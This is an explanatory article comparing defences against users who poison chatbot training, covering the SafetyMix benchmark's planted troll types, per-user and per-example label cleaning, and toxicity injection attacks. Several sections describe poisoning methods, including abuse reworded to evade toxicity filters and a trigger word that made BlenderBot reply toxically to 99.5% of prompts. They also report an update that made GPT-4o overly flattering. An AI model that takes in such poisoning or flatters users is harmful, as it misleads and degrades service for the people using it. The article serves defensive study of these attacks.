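# Do defences against malicious chatbot users that win on synthetic benchmarks also win on real deployment data?

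## How chatbots learn from their users, and what it means for a result to transfer

Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that a developer first trains to predict text and then adjusts using examples of good replies and ratings of the model's own replies. Paid annotators supply most of those ratings, but users can supply them too. Many users give feedback in good faith (helpers), while others give wrong feedback, on purpose or through carelessness (trolls).

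A defence is a training procedure designed to limit the harm from wrong or malicious labels. Researchers usually compare defences on benchmarks in which they have planted the bad labellers themselves, and the defence that wins there may not win on feedback from the public. Whether it does depends on how user feedback reaches the model, what is wrong with that feedback, and what counts as winning.

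### From a conversation to a training signal

A developer releases a chatbot and users talk to it. Some of them press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, complain, or rephrase their request. Ratings that users give without being asked or paid are called organic feedback, and the stored conversations and feedback are the deployment logs. The developer trains a model on these logs and releases a new version of the chatbot, whose users produce the next logs.

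Developers can use data from users to train a classifier, a model that sorts messages into classes such as safe and unsafe. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), users write messages and label them, and a classifier learns from both. Developers can also train a reward model, which scores replies by estimating how well people would like them, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. Or they can fine-tune the chatbot directly (continue its training on a small, chosen set of examples) on replies that seemed to please users.

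A commercial product may mix all of these. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did so over 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logs the live traffic, filters it for privacy and safety, thins out near-duplicates and caps each character at 3% of the conversations. Annotators rank alternative replies to a sample of the remaining traffic, and Meta trains a reward model on the rankings. It also trains small classifiers on users' behaviour to predict whether a reply will get a thumbs-up, or whether the user will write again within ten minutes. To build the next version, candidate models answer logged prompts several times, the reward model scores the answers, and the best answer to each prompt joins the training set if its score clears a threshold. The classifiers' predictions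 help with this selection.

A stranger's thumbs-up therefore influences Meta's chatbot only indirectly, at two removes. This is deliberate. Nie and colleagues found the user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and they give the annotators' rankings the leading role. OpenAI used such feedback more directly in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

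### Why developers want the feedback, and why it is risky

Developers train chatbots on conversations with users partly because annotators are expensive and good ones are in short supply, as Ju and colleagues point out. Researchers who write annotation tasks also end up deciding what the chatbot is good at, whereas user logs come from people who want something from it.

Users also give a lot of feedback in their messages, not just through rating buttons. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, but 26.5% retried a request with some correction or clarification. The share of these retries rose to 83% after the fifth turn of a conversation.

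The same experiments give a sense of the risk. Jin and colleagues trained a model on replies that they had rewritten in line with users' corrections. Without a quality filter on the rewrites, the model gained 2.5 points on an evaluation built from users' own conversations and 3.3 on standard tests. With the filter, it gained 23.4 and 17.7. Most of the gain therefore depended on discarding part of the data, but it is unknown how much of the damage came from trolls, because the discarded part also included poor prompts and feedback from honest users who had changed their minds.

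The usual cautionary tale about malicious users is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft opened to the public on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft's website told visitors that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within a day Tay was posting offensive tweets. Microsoft took it offline, apologised, and blamed a group of users for a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). Tay is therefore good evidence that organised users will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but much weaker evidence that they did so through its training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that users can corrupt a model through training. It showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, can change the behaviour of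 a feedback-trained model for everybody.

### Kinds of wrong feedback

Label noise is the technical term for labels that differ from the truth. The standard way to describe it, which Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, set out in their survey, is a table of probabilities called a transition matrix:

$$T_{ij} = p(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\tilde{y}$ is the label in the data, and $T_{ij}$ is the chance that a message of true class $i$ gets label $j$. If users mark replies as safe or unsafe, the matrix $T$ has four entries.

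In the simplest kind of label noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. For example, a phone app might place its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons so close together that one tap in twenty hits the wrong one, whatever the reply was. Noise can also depend on the class. Users who find crude jokes funny might mark 40% of unsafe replies as safe but hardly ever mark a harmless reply as unsafe. Noise can also depend on the individual message, in which case the probability that a reply of class $i$ is labelled $j$ is $p(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i, x)$, where $x$ is the message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found a case of this in real logs, where users tended to praise replies that went along with improper requests. Song and colleagues observe that most algorithms in the field address noise that does not depend on the message, because message-dependent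 noise is hard to model.

For chatbots, the noise also depends on who is labelling, which affects what a defence can detect. Suppose that 100 users each label ten messages. Half are helpers who make no mistakes, and half are trolls who flip six labels out of ten, so 300 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If all 100 users were instead equally sloppy and each got about three labels wrong, the total and the transition matrix for the pooled data would be the same. A per-example defence, which judges each labelled message on its own, cannot distinguish the two cases if trolls and helpers write similar messages. A per-user defence can, because it also considers the same person's other messages, and the errors are concentrated among the trolls in the first case but spread evenly across users in the second. If errors are more concentrated among planted trolls than among real ones, the benchmark will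 overstate the advantage of per-user defences.

Users' motives also affect the kind of errors they make. Ju and colleagues distinguish unengaged users from those who are engaged and malicious. Malicious users' errors are less random than those of unengaged users, and may lean in one direction and fall exactly where the model is weakest.

Sincere dissenters are harder to classify. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. When someone in the second group gives a long answer a thumbs-down, that rating is honest and, for that person, correct. But to score a defence on real data, somebody has to decide which labels were right, usually by comparing them with gold labels from trusted annotators. If the annotators like long answers, the dissenter's thumbs-down counts as an error. A per-user defence that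 drops anyone who disagrees too often will drop dissenters along with trolls.

Some misleading feedback fits none of these descriptions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated customers who could see only their conversation with an AI agent and thanked it without being able to check whether it had done the job. When a small model was trained each night on the attempts these customers seemed to approve of, 80% of those attempts were failures. The customers were simulated, but real customers also sometimes thank people who haven't helped them. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025. It concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably helped to make an updated model overly flattering. The company began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

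### What researchers gain by planting the labellers

A planted labeller is a simulated user whose wrong labels follow a known rule. The researcher takes messages with trusted labels, assigns them to invented users, and corrupts some of the labels, for instance by flipping 80% of the trolls' labels. This produces synthetic noise, as opposed to the real noise in labels that people provide.

In a synthetic benchmark, the researcher knows which labels are wrong. Ju and colleagues, who built one called SafetyMix, could therefore remove exactly the bad data before training a classifier and measure how well a perfect defence would do. Nobody can run that comparison on raw logs. The researcher can also raise the share of flipped labels step by step while holding everything else fixed. In a deployment, the researcher can't set the share of trolls and has to pay annotators to find out what it is.

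Researchers who simulate malicious users have to assume that their rule for generating errors resembles what such users do, and that the amount of error is about right. They also have to assume that each simulated user labels roughly as many messages as a real one and behaves consistently as one type of user. In *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, a survey of work on images, Li and Zhu (2024) judge the existing noise patterns to be "either far-from-reality or uncontrollable". They point out that even methods in which the error depends on the individual picture imitate the mistakes of neural networks, which differ from those people make. For chatbots, there may be no single pattern of behaviour to simulate. Ju and colleagues warn that trolls probably behave differently from one deployment to another, and cite the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot for Chinese users.

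### Three things "it transfers" can mean

A claim that a benchmark result transfers to real data could mean that the defence gets the same score there, that it improves on ordinary training by the same amount, or that it keeps its place in the ranking. A defence can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. The error rates below are invented, and lower is better.

| Training method | Benchmark | Logs, case 1 | Logs, case 2 |
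|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| Defence A | 22% | 13% | 10% |
| Defence B | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| Defence C | 12% | 11% | 15% |

In case 1, the real users are better behaved than the planted ones, so ordinary training suffers less harm and a defence has less to undo. The gain from defence C falls from 18 points to 3, but the order of the three defences stays the same. In case 2, the order reverses, and C does worse than no defence. That could happen if C discards every user it suspects and most of the suspects are honest people with unusual tastes. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is 1 in case 1 and −1 in case 2.

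The score is the least useful of the three. In case 1, C's error rate is nearly the same on the benchmark (12%) and the logs (11%), although its gain is five-sixths smaller on the logs. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of gold labels, which can determine whether a gain appears at all. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model matched the verdicts of single annotators 59.0% of the time, no better than before training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same model was right 70.9% of the time, four points better than before training.

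A developer needs the ranking to transfer in order to choose between defences, and the gain to transfer in order to decide whether a defence is worth using, since every defence takes computing time and some good data. In practice, small gains also make rankings hard to establish. With 1,000 gold-labelled test messages and an error rate around 12%, the standard error of each score is about one percentage point, the same size as the gaps between the defences in case 1. A real experiment of that size could easily have ranked them in a different order by chance.

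### Catching bad labels and training a better model

Most defences first find suspicious labels, then train a model on the remaining data. Researchers can measure the first step by precision (the share of flagged messages that were actually bad) and recall (the share of bad messages that were flagged), and the second by the trained model's error rate. Better precision and recall often don't come with a lower error rate.

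Ju and colleagues found that a defence can be worse at detection and still produce a better classifier. On SafetyMix, with trolls who flip most of their labels, a defence that discards whole users reached 67% precision and 69% recall, while one that discards single messages reached 57% precision and 68% recall. Yet the classifier trained on the data left after discarding single messages had an error rate of 19%, against 23% after discarding whole users. Ju and colleagues explain that throwing out a user is too severe, because a part-time troll also supplies correct labels. Song and colleagues call the general problem over-cleaning and describe it as an old weakness of methods that filter data. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the precision and recall figures imply that discarding users removed fewer good messages while catching about as many bad ones. The error rate presumably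 also depends on which messages remain.

Kongsilp's experiments with models that learned nightly support the same conclusion. Across 97 runs on a simulated shopping task, models with a smaller share of failures among their lessons tended to end up better (rank correlation −0.81 between failure share and final performance), so clean data helped. But the most careful filter let through so few lessons that its models got worse anyway. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes, though by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work. These were very small models with simulated users, and a large chatbot with millions of users would not run short of lessons so quickly.

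Detection takes much less work to measure on deployment logs, since it needs only a sample of gold labels and no retraining. Ju and colleagues measured only detection on the logs of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot of 2022. But a better classifier or reward model does not necessarily produce a better chatbot. When Nie and colleagues compared the twelfth version of Meta's character model with its predecessor, the reward model scored the new version's replies to users' prompts higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Meta then tested the new version on live users for a week, and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%.

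## SafetyMix, a benchmark with planted trolls

SafetyMix, which Ju and colleagues released in 2022, tests defences on a small, simple task. Simulated users submit messages and label each one safe or unsafe, and half of the users are trolls. A defence has to train a classifier on their labels. The score is the classifier's error rate on 1,000 other messages, all correctly labelled.

Each run has 200 training messages and 24 validation messages (a separate batch that shows when to stop training). A user contributes about ten messages, so a training set contains about 20 users, ten of them trolls. The dataset is tiny compared with a public chatbot's logs, and its share of trolls is very high. But the benchmark gave researchers a common set of trolls for testing defences, and it produced a claim that developers would like to rely on. According to the paper's abstract, user-based methods work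 best "in a variety of settings".

### Where the messages come from

The users in SafetyMix are invented, but their messages were written by crowdworkers for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an offensive message as one that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a stranger on the internet. In the standard collection, workers wrote something offensive. In the adversarial collection, they had to write something that they considered offensive but that a trained classifier marked as safe. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new messages, which made the task harder. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

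The two collections differ a lot in their language. When annotators examined 100 offensive messages from each, they found profanity in 13% of the standard ones and in none of the adversarial ones. Figurative language went the other way, from 11% to 19%, and so did negation, from 12% to 23%. A classifier has trouble with adversarial messages even when everybody labels honestly. One that Dinan and colleagues trained on the standard collection scored 88.0 on standard test messages and 41.8 on adversarial ones. (The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.)

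In both collections, the safe messages are harmless small talk from conversations between two people getting to know each other, and two crowdworkers approved each message. So only the unsafe messages in an "adversarial" set, a tenth of the total, are difficult.

SafetyMix draws on a pool of 30,000 messages, half from each collection, without any surrounding conversation, so it leaves out trolling that depends on context. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is harmless by itself but cruel as a reply to someone asking about self-harm. They also let workers attack their best single-message classifier by continuing a conversation, and the average score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89.

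### Helpers and six kinds of troll

SafetyMix defines each type of user by the messages they submit and the rule that corrupts their labels. The project page by Ju and colleagues lists one type of helper and six types of troll. The last two columns of the table below give the error probabilities from each type's transition matrix, where N is a flip rate that the researcher chooses.

| User | Messages | Safe message marked unsafe | Unsafe message marked safe |
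|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard | 0 | 0 |
| Standard troll | Standard | N | N |
| Master troll | Adversarial | N | N |
| Lazy troll | Standard | N/2 | N/2 |
| Safe troll | Both kinds | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe troll | Both kinds | 1 | 0 |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | (submits none) | 1 |

For a standard troll who flips 80% of labels, the full matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

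with safe before unsafe in both rows and columns. Lazy trolls have "noisy" labels. If that means labels drawn at random, half of them come out right by luck, which is why the table has N/2.

Helpers in SafetyMix never make mistakes, so any disagreement between a user and the truth is a sign of a troll. This makes the task easier for defences that judge each user on their record than it would be among ordinary people, who sometimes misread a message, press the wrong button or have an unusual sense of humour.

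The troll types differ in how many of the labels on unsafe messages they corrupt. When standard trolls with N at 80% are mixed with an equal number of helpers, 40% of those labels are wrong, so correct labels are still the majority. With safe trolls in the same mix, the share rises to 50%, because they mark every unsafe message as safe while the helpers mark every one as unsafe. Gaslight trolls push it higher by submitting only unsafe messages. Ten of them contribute 100 unsafe messages marked safe, while ten helpers contribute 100 messages, only some of them unsafe. The share of unsafe messages in the training set with the wrong label is then 91% if a tenth of the helpers' messages are unsafe, and 67% if half are.

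### The six defences

Five of the six defences begin with cross-validation, which checks each label using a model that was not trained on it. The steps below follow the code that Ju and colleagues published.

1. Split the training messages into three parts. Train a classifier on two of them and let it score the third, then repeat so that every part gets its scores from a classifier trained on the other two.
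2. Use the scores to find suspicious labels, and correct or remove them.
3. Train a classifier on the cleaned training set, and use it to score and clean the validation messages, which also come from a mixture of helpers and trolls.
4. Train the final classifier on the cleaned training set, with the cleaned validation set to decide when to stop.

The validation set needs cleaning because training stops when accuracy on it stops improving. If trolls wrote half of it, the procedure may pick the version of the classifier that best matches their labels. The set has only 24 messages, so one wrong label changes the measured accuracy by about four percentage points.

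The procedure trains five classifiers instead of the usual one. This takes little compute with the model used, a 12-layer network pre-trained on Reddit text, but would take much more with a large modern chatbot.

The defences use the scores differently. *Per-example flipping* reverses a label when the classifier's disagreement with it exceeds a threshold, while *per-example removal* discards the message. Flipping keeps more data, but when the classifier is wrong, flipping makes a correct label incorrect, whereas removal only loses a correctly labelled message.

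*Soft bootstrapping* is the exception that does without cross-validation. It comes from work on images by Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, and changes the training target instead of the data. Ordinary training pushes the classifier towards the given label. Soft bootstrapping pushes it towards a mixture of that label and its own current prediction:

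$$L = -\sum_{k} \left[\beta\, t_k + (1-\beta)\, q_k\right] \log q_k$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the class the user chose and 0 for the other, $q_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$, and $\beta$ is the weight given to the user's label. Suppose a troll marks an insult as safe, the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being unsafe, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The target for "safe" falls from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the troll's label still pulls the classifier the wrong way, but less strongly. Reed and colleagues reason that a learner's own predictions can be given more weight as it improves, and warn that one that gives its labels too little weight may become "delusional". The formula ignores who gave the label, so this is also a per-example defence.

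*Per-user removal* averages the doubts about all of a user's messages and discards the user if the average is too high. *Per-user plus per-example removal* (the combined method, for short) uses a test of the user together with a test of the message, so that it need not throw away everything a suspect has submitted. *Soft PURR* blends the two kinds of evidence into one score for each message:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, s_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

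Here $s_i$ is the doubt score for message $i$, and the sum runs over the $n$ messages from the same user. When $\alpha$ is 1, only the message's own score counts, and soft PURR becomes a per-example defence. When $\alpha$ is 0, only the user's average counts. Ju and colleagues reverse this in their text, where they describe $\alpha = 0$ as the per-example method, which matters to anyone implementing it from the description. If each user gives only one label, the average equals the single score, so soft PURR changes nothing.

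### One user, scored by hand

Here is an invented standard troll with five messages, four of them wrongly labelled. The doubt is the cross-validation classifier's estimate of the probability that the label is wrong. The doubts are also invented, and the threshold and $\alpha$ are both 0.5.

| Message | User's label | Correct? | Doubt | Soft PURR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i hate you" | Safe | No | 0.90 | 0.75 |
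| "hi how are you?" | Unsafe | No | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "i bake bread on sundays" | Unsafe | No | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| "your face could stop a clock" | Safe | No | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| "my dog loves the beach" | Safe | Yes | 0.15 | 0.375 |

Per-example removal discards the first three messages and misses the fourth, an insult with no rude words in it. Per-example flipping instead reverses the labels of the same three messages, which yields three more correct labels, but it also leaves the insult marked as safe.

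The user's average doubt is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 5 = 0.60, which is over the threshold, so per-user removal discards all five messages. This removes the insult that per-example removal missed, but also the correctly labelled message about the dog. Soft PURR does best on this user. The user's high average doubt raises the insult's score from 0.45 to 0.525, just enough to remove it, while the message about the dog scores 0.375 and is kept.

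The combined method can use the average doubt to decide that this user is suspect and the individual doubts to choose which messages to discard. With the same threshold for both, it would remove the same three messages as per-example removal. It can still do better overall by keeping correct messages from helpers. For example, a helper with an average doubt of 0.2 might correctly label one odd message that gets a doubt of 0.6. Per-example removal discards that message, but a defence that also uses the helper's low average can keep it. Soft PURR keeps it too, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 is only 0.4.

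Real doubts are messier, because the cross-validation classifiers in SafetyMix are each trained on only about 133 messages, and with 80% flipping about 53 of those have the wrong label. The finished safety classifier of Dinan and colleagues, trained on many thousands of correctly labelled messages, gives "i hate you" a 99.95% chance of being unsafe. The cross-validation classifiers' predictions must be far less confident, so averaging ten doubts about the same person should help.

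### Results with standard trolls

It helps, though not in every form. The table shows the error rates that Ju and colleagues report for standard trolls. The oracle is a classifier trained after removing exactly the bad data, and the last column shows how much of the gap in error rate between ordinary training and the oracle each defence closes.

| Training method | Error rate | Share of the possible gain |
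|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31% | 0% |
| Per-user removal | 23% | 35% |
| Per-example removal | 19% | 52% |
| Combined method | 12% | 83% |
| Oracle | 8% | 100% |

The combined method clearly does best of the three defences shown, scoring within four points of a defence that is given all the answers. Plain per-user removal does worst. If "user-based methods work best" means that judging users works better than judging messages, these figures show the opposite.

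Per-user removal performs worse than per-example removal despite its higher precision (67% against 57%) and practically equal recall. If trolls flip 80% of their labels, 80 of the 200 messages are mislabelled. Per-user removal then discards about 82 messages, 55 of them mislabelled. Because it removes all of a user's messages, this corresponds to roughly seven trolls and one helper. It leaves 118 messages, of which 21% are mislabelled. Per-example removal discards about 95 messages, 54 of them mislabelled, and leaves 105, of which 25% are mislabelled.

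Per-user removal may do worse partly because the wrong labels it misses are more harmful. When three trolls escape it, all their labels stay in the training set, including blatant ones such as "i hate you" marked as safe. The wrong labels that survive per-example removal are those the cross-validation classifier rated as plausible, so they presumably cause fewer additional errors in the final classifier. This would also explain the success of the combined method, which can remove blatant errors one by one and use the user's record to avoid discarding helpers' good messages. Comparing the surviving labels would test this guess.

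The precision and recall figures may also describe slightly different classifiers from the error rates, because Ju and colleagues give precision and recall for their best-performing models but average the error rates over five or ten runs. They report no error bars, and with only about 20 users in a training set, one more missed troll can noticeably change a run's result. The 19-point gap between ordinary training and the combined method is too large for this to matter, but the four-point gap between per-example and per-user removal could be chance.

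### The gaslight failure

Ordinary training has an error rate of 21% against gaslight trolls. Every per-user defence does worse, with error rates from 28% to 38%, despite requiring five rounds of training.

Ordinary training does better against gaslight trolls (21%) than against standard ones (31%), even though gaslight trolls mislabel most of the unsafe messages. This is probably because gaslight trolls submit veiled insults, while helpers submit standard messages, with more swearing and plainer abuse. A classifier can learn from the helpers that plain abuse is unsafe and from the trolls that veiled insults are fine. The second lesson is false, but classifiers often miss veiled insults even when trained on honest labels. Standard trolls do more damage because they put false labels on the same kinds of message that helpers label correctly.

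The same separation misleads the defences. When cross-validation scores a gaslight troll, the classifier has been trained on messages from the other gaslight trolls, all of them veiled insults marked as safe. It therefore predicts "safe" for this troll's veiled insults too, which matches the troll's labels. It would tend to predict "safe" even without the other trolls' messages, because crowdworkers originally wrote these insults to get past a classifier. All ten of the troll's messages raise little doubt, so the troll's average doubt is low.

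When helpers mark hostile messages as unsafe, their labels conflict with the many hostile messages marked as safe, and the classifier's uncertainty rises. If the helpers' average uncertainty rises above the trolls', a per-user defence starts to remove helpers. Removing five of the ten helpers and no trolls would raise the trolls' share of the training set from a half to two-thirds. The remaining labels would also look more consistent, because half the helpers who contradicted the trolls would be gone.

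A per-example defence can make the same mistake about a single message, but it doesn't extend that verdict to the user's other nine messages. Averaging scores over a user reduces random errors but not systematic ones, and it can make systematic errors more harmful by making the verdict on each user more certain.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) makes a related objection to the whole approach, that cross-validation relies on an abundance of helpers. If standard trolls flip 80% of their labels, correct labels outnumber wrong ones until trolls make up 62.5% of users. But if a tenth of helpers' messages are unsafe, each gaslight troll submits ten unsafe messages to a helper's one, so gaslight trolls supply most of the labels on unsafe messages once they make up just over 9% of users.

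A later theoretical result suggests that a cleverer defence of the same kind would not solve this. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies learners that choose actions and rely on other people's feedback to judge the results. It concludes that when most of the feedback in some context is hostile, no way of combining the feedback can recover the truth, and outside audits are both necessary and sufficient. The setting is more abstract than SafetyMix, and a classifier pre-trained on Reddit brings some outside knowledge of language. But unsafe messages under gaslighting are a context with a hostile majority, and the natural equivalent of an audit would be a small set of messages labelled by people the developer trusts.

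Because the benchmark specifies how its trolls behave, a developer can easily tailor a defence to them. For example, a gaslight troll never uses the label "unsafe", so a developer could catch all the gaslight trolls by discarding every user who has given ten labels without using it once. This rule would hardly ever discard a helper if half of the helpers' messages are unsafe, but it would wrongly discard about 35% of helpers if only a tenth are, since the chance of ten safe messages in a row is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Against unsafe trolls, who use the label for everything, the same rule would catch nobody and discard only helpers.

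### Choosing a defence from these results

The ranking of methods on SafetyMix changes with the type of troll, even when nearly everything else stays the same. With standard trolls, the combined method beats ordinary training by 19 points and per-user removal beats it by eight, but with gaslight trolls both do worse than ordinary training. The benchmark therefore doesn't give a single ranking that could be tested against real data. To apply its results, a developer has to know or guess which of the planted trolls the real ones resemble.

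The results can still help a developer who has to guess which kind of troll a service has. Suppose that the trolls are either all standard or all gaslight, and that the developer is choosing between ordinary training and the combined method. The combined method gains 19 points if the trolls are standard and loses between 7 and 17 if they are gaslight. On average it does better unless the developer thinks the probability of gaslight trolls is above 73%, if the loss is 7 points, or 53%, if it is 17. Gaslighting also takes more effort, since every message has to be offensive in a way that a classifier misses, so the combined method looks like the better bet for most services. However, the calculation assumes the benchmark's 50% share of trolls and its faultless helpers, and both of those favour using a defence.

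Ju and colleagues then tested their methods on conversations from a deployed chatbot and report similar results. Other researchers can rerun the benchmark and change the flip rate, because the code is in release 1.7.0 of ParlAI, the open-source dialogue toolkit that also included BlenderBot 3. ParlAI's owner archived the repository in November 2023 and no longer updates it.

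## Later experiments with planted attackers

On SafetyMix, the ranking of defences changed with the type of troll. Other researchers have since planted attackers elsewhere in training: among users who rate the same messages, in the conversations that a chatbot learns to imitate, and in the comparisons between replies that many current language models learn from. These experiments show how much a ranking can change when only the attacker changes, but none of them used a chatbot's deployment logs, so they can't show directly whether a ranking transfers to deployment.

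### When several users rate the same message

Michael John Ilagan's *Learning to love diligent trolls* kept SafetyMix's task but changed how messages are labelled. In SafetyMix, each message has one label, from the user who submitted it. In Ilagan's simulation, messages come from a shared pool and five users label each one. The idea comes from automated essay scoring, where several examiners mark the same essays and the developer has to allow for some examiners being stricter than others.

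A statistical method called latent class analysis then infers the true labels from the pattern of agreement, without looking at the text. It assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, A or B, and that each user has a personal probability of answering "safe" for each group. The probability that a message belongs to group A is then

$$P(A \mid \text{labels}) \propto P(A)\prod_{u} P(\text{label from user } u \mid A)$$

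where the product runs over the users who rated it. The method starts from rough guesses, sorts the messages, re-estimates each user's habits from the sorted messages, and repeats until the numbers settle. The labels alone can't reveal which of two opposed camps is honest, so Ilagan assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one.

For example, suppose that 30% of messages are unsafe, and that an unsafe message goes to two helpers who are right 95% of the time and three trolls who are wrong 95% of the time. The most likely result is two votes for "unsafe" and three for "safe", so a majority vote gets it wrong. But once the method has estimated the users' habits, it treats a troll's "safe" vote as evidence that the message is unsafe. Given these votes, the weights are 0.3 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 for unsafe and 0.7 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000002 for safe, so the odds are about a million to one that the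 message is unsafe.

Ilagan compared latent class analysis with majority vote in 16 conditions, by combining two values of each of four factors:

- 10% or 30% of messages were unsafe.
- 50% or 90% of users were trolls.
- Trolls corrupted 80% or 95% of their labels.
- Trolls corrupted a label either by reversing it ("diligent" trolls) or by picking one at random ("lazy" trolls).

Each run had 200 messages and 50 users, and helpers made honest mistakes on 5% of their labels, unlike the faultless helpers in SafetyMix.

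Latent class analysis was highly accurate when 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. Under those settings 86% of all labels are wrong, so a majority of five raters would be right only about 2% of the time. Labels from reliably wrong users are still as useful as those from reliably right users, provided that the developer can tell the two groups apart. When 90% of users were instead lazy trolls, who answer at random, latent class analysis was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote. This makes sense, because about 58% of messages then have no helper among their five raters, and random answers carry no information about the correct label. Majority vote would be right about 63% of the time in this case, which is worse than calling every message safe.

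Ilagan lacked the computing resources to run the SafetyMix defences for comparison, so he didn't test his objection that cross-validation needs plenty of helpers. He does report that the shared test set has 900 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. A classifier that calls everything safe would therefore have an error rate of 10%, lower than the 12% of SafetyMix's combined method against standard trolls. A low error rate on that test doesn't by itself show that a classifier has learned to recognise abuse.

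The method would be hard to use on a public chatbot, because people's chats are private and normally only one user rates each reply. A developer would have to show users each other's conversations, and would need five times as many labels as SafetyMix for the same number of messages. Ilagan also found that enlarging the pool of users made the results worse if the number of raters per message stayed the same, and a popular chatbot has an enormous pool. The method also can't handle anyone who has used only one of the two labels. It would first have to drop SafetyMix's safe trolls and unsafe trolls, along with about one helper in twenty if 10% of messages are unsafe.

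### When the attackers talk to the chatbot

A troll doesn't need to label anything if the chatbot learns by imitating what users write. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, simulated this in a loop:

1. A chatbot holds thousands of ten-turn conversations with simulated users.
2. In a chosen share of the conversations, an automated attacker contributes abusive lines.
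3. The researchers fine-tune the chatbot on the users' side of the conversations.
4. They measure how often its new replies are toxic.

They tested two small chatbots, one built on the language model BART and the other a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, Meta's earlier series of chatbots. Other chatbots simulated the honest users, because recruiting people to talk to an abusive system would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

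With attackers in 30% of conversations, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to up to 22% of harmless prompts and 61% of toxic ones. BlenderBot was more resistant, at 8% and 43%, perhaps because Meta had trained it on conversations chosen for empathy and good manners. With attackers in only 1% of conversations, toxic replies to harmless prompts stayed at 0.2% or less, but the BART chatbot still gave toxic replies to up to 14% of toxic prompts. In a separate test, attackers used a particular word to trigger toxic replies from BlenderBot, which worked for 99.5% of prompts containing the word.

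All four defences were per-example and built on a toxicity classifier. Two filtered the training data, one with the researchers' own classifier and the other with Perspective API, a public service from Google. The third, a two-stage filter, also screened the chatbot's replies. The fourth, safety tags, kept the toxic examples but marked them as toxic, so the developer could later ask the chatbot for "clean" replies. Weeks and colleagues tested each defence against an ordinary attacker and an evasive one who reworded the abuse to get past a toxicity classifier. The table shows how often the BART chatbot gave a toxic reply to a toxic prompt.

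| Defence | Ordinary attacker | Evasive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.8% |
| Researchers' own filter | 5.9% | 36.7% |
| Perspective filter | 10.9% | 31.0% |
| Two-stage filter | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Safety tags | 6.6% | 33.5% |

The two-stage filter ranks first against both the ordinary and the evasive attacker, but the other three defences reverse their order. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0, so the order against an ordinary attacker is no help overall in predicting the order against an evasive one. For BlenderBot, the Perspective filter moved from last place to first, although it beat the two-stage filter by only half a percentage point.

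Some of this reversal probably comes from the measurement. In the test with ordinary attackers, the researchers used their own classifier both in the defences and to score the chatbot's replies. Any abuse it failed to recognise would therefore get past the filter and also go uncounted in the score. This favours every defence except the Perspective filter. For the evasive attacker, the researchers retrained the scoring classifier on reworded abuse, which made the comparison fairer.

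The results with ordinary attackers also depend on the developer knowing what kind of abuse to expect. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter on insults alone, the share of toxic messages it caught fell from 97% to 70% for the BART chatbot and from 96% to 60% for BlenderBot.

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a later defence from largely the same team, depends less on the filter. It replaces a flagged reply with a harmless one instead of deleting it, then trains the chatbot to prefer the replacement to the original, using direct preference optimisation (explained below). When the team reran the evasive attack on the BART chatbot, toxic prompts drew toxic replies 54.8% of the time with no defence, 18.1% with the two-stage filter and 0.6% with Optimus.

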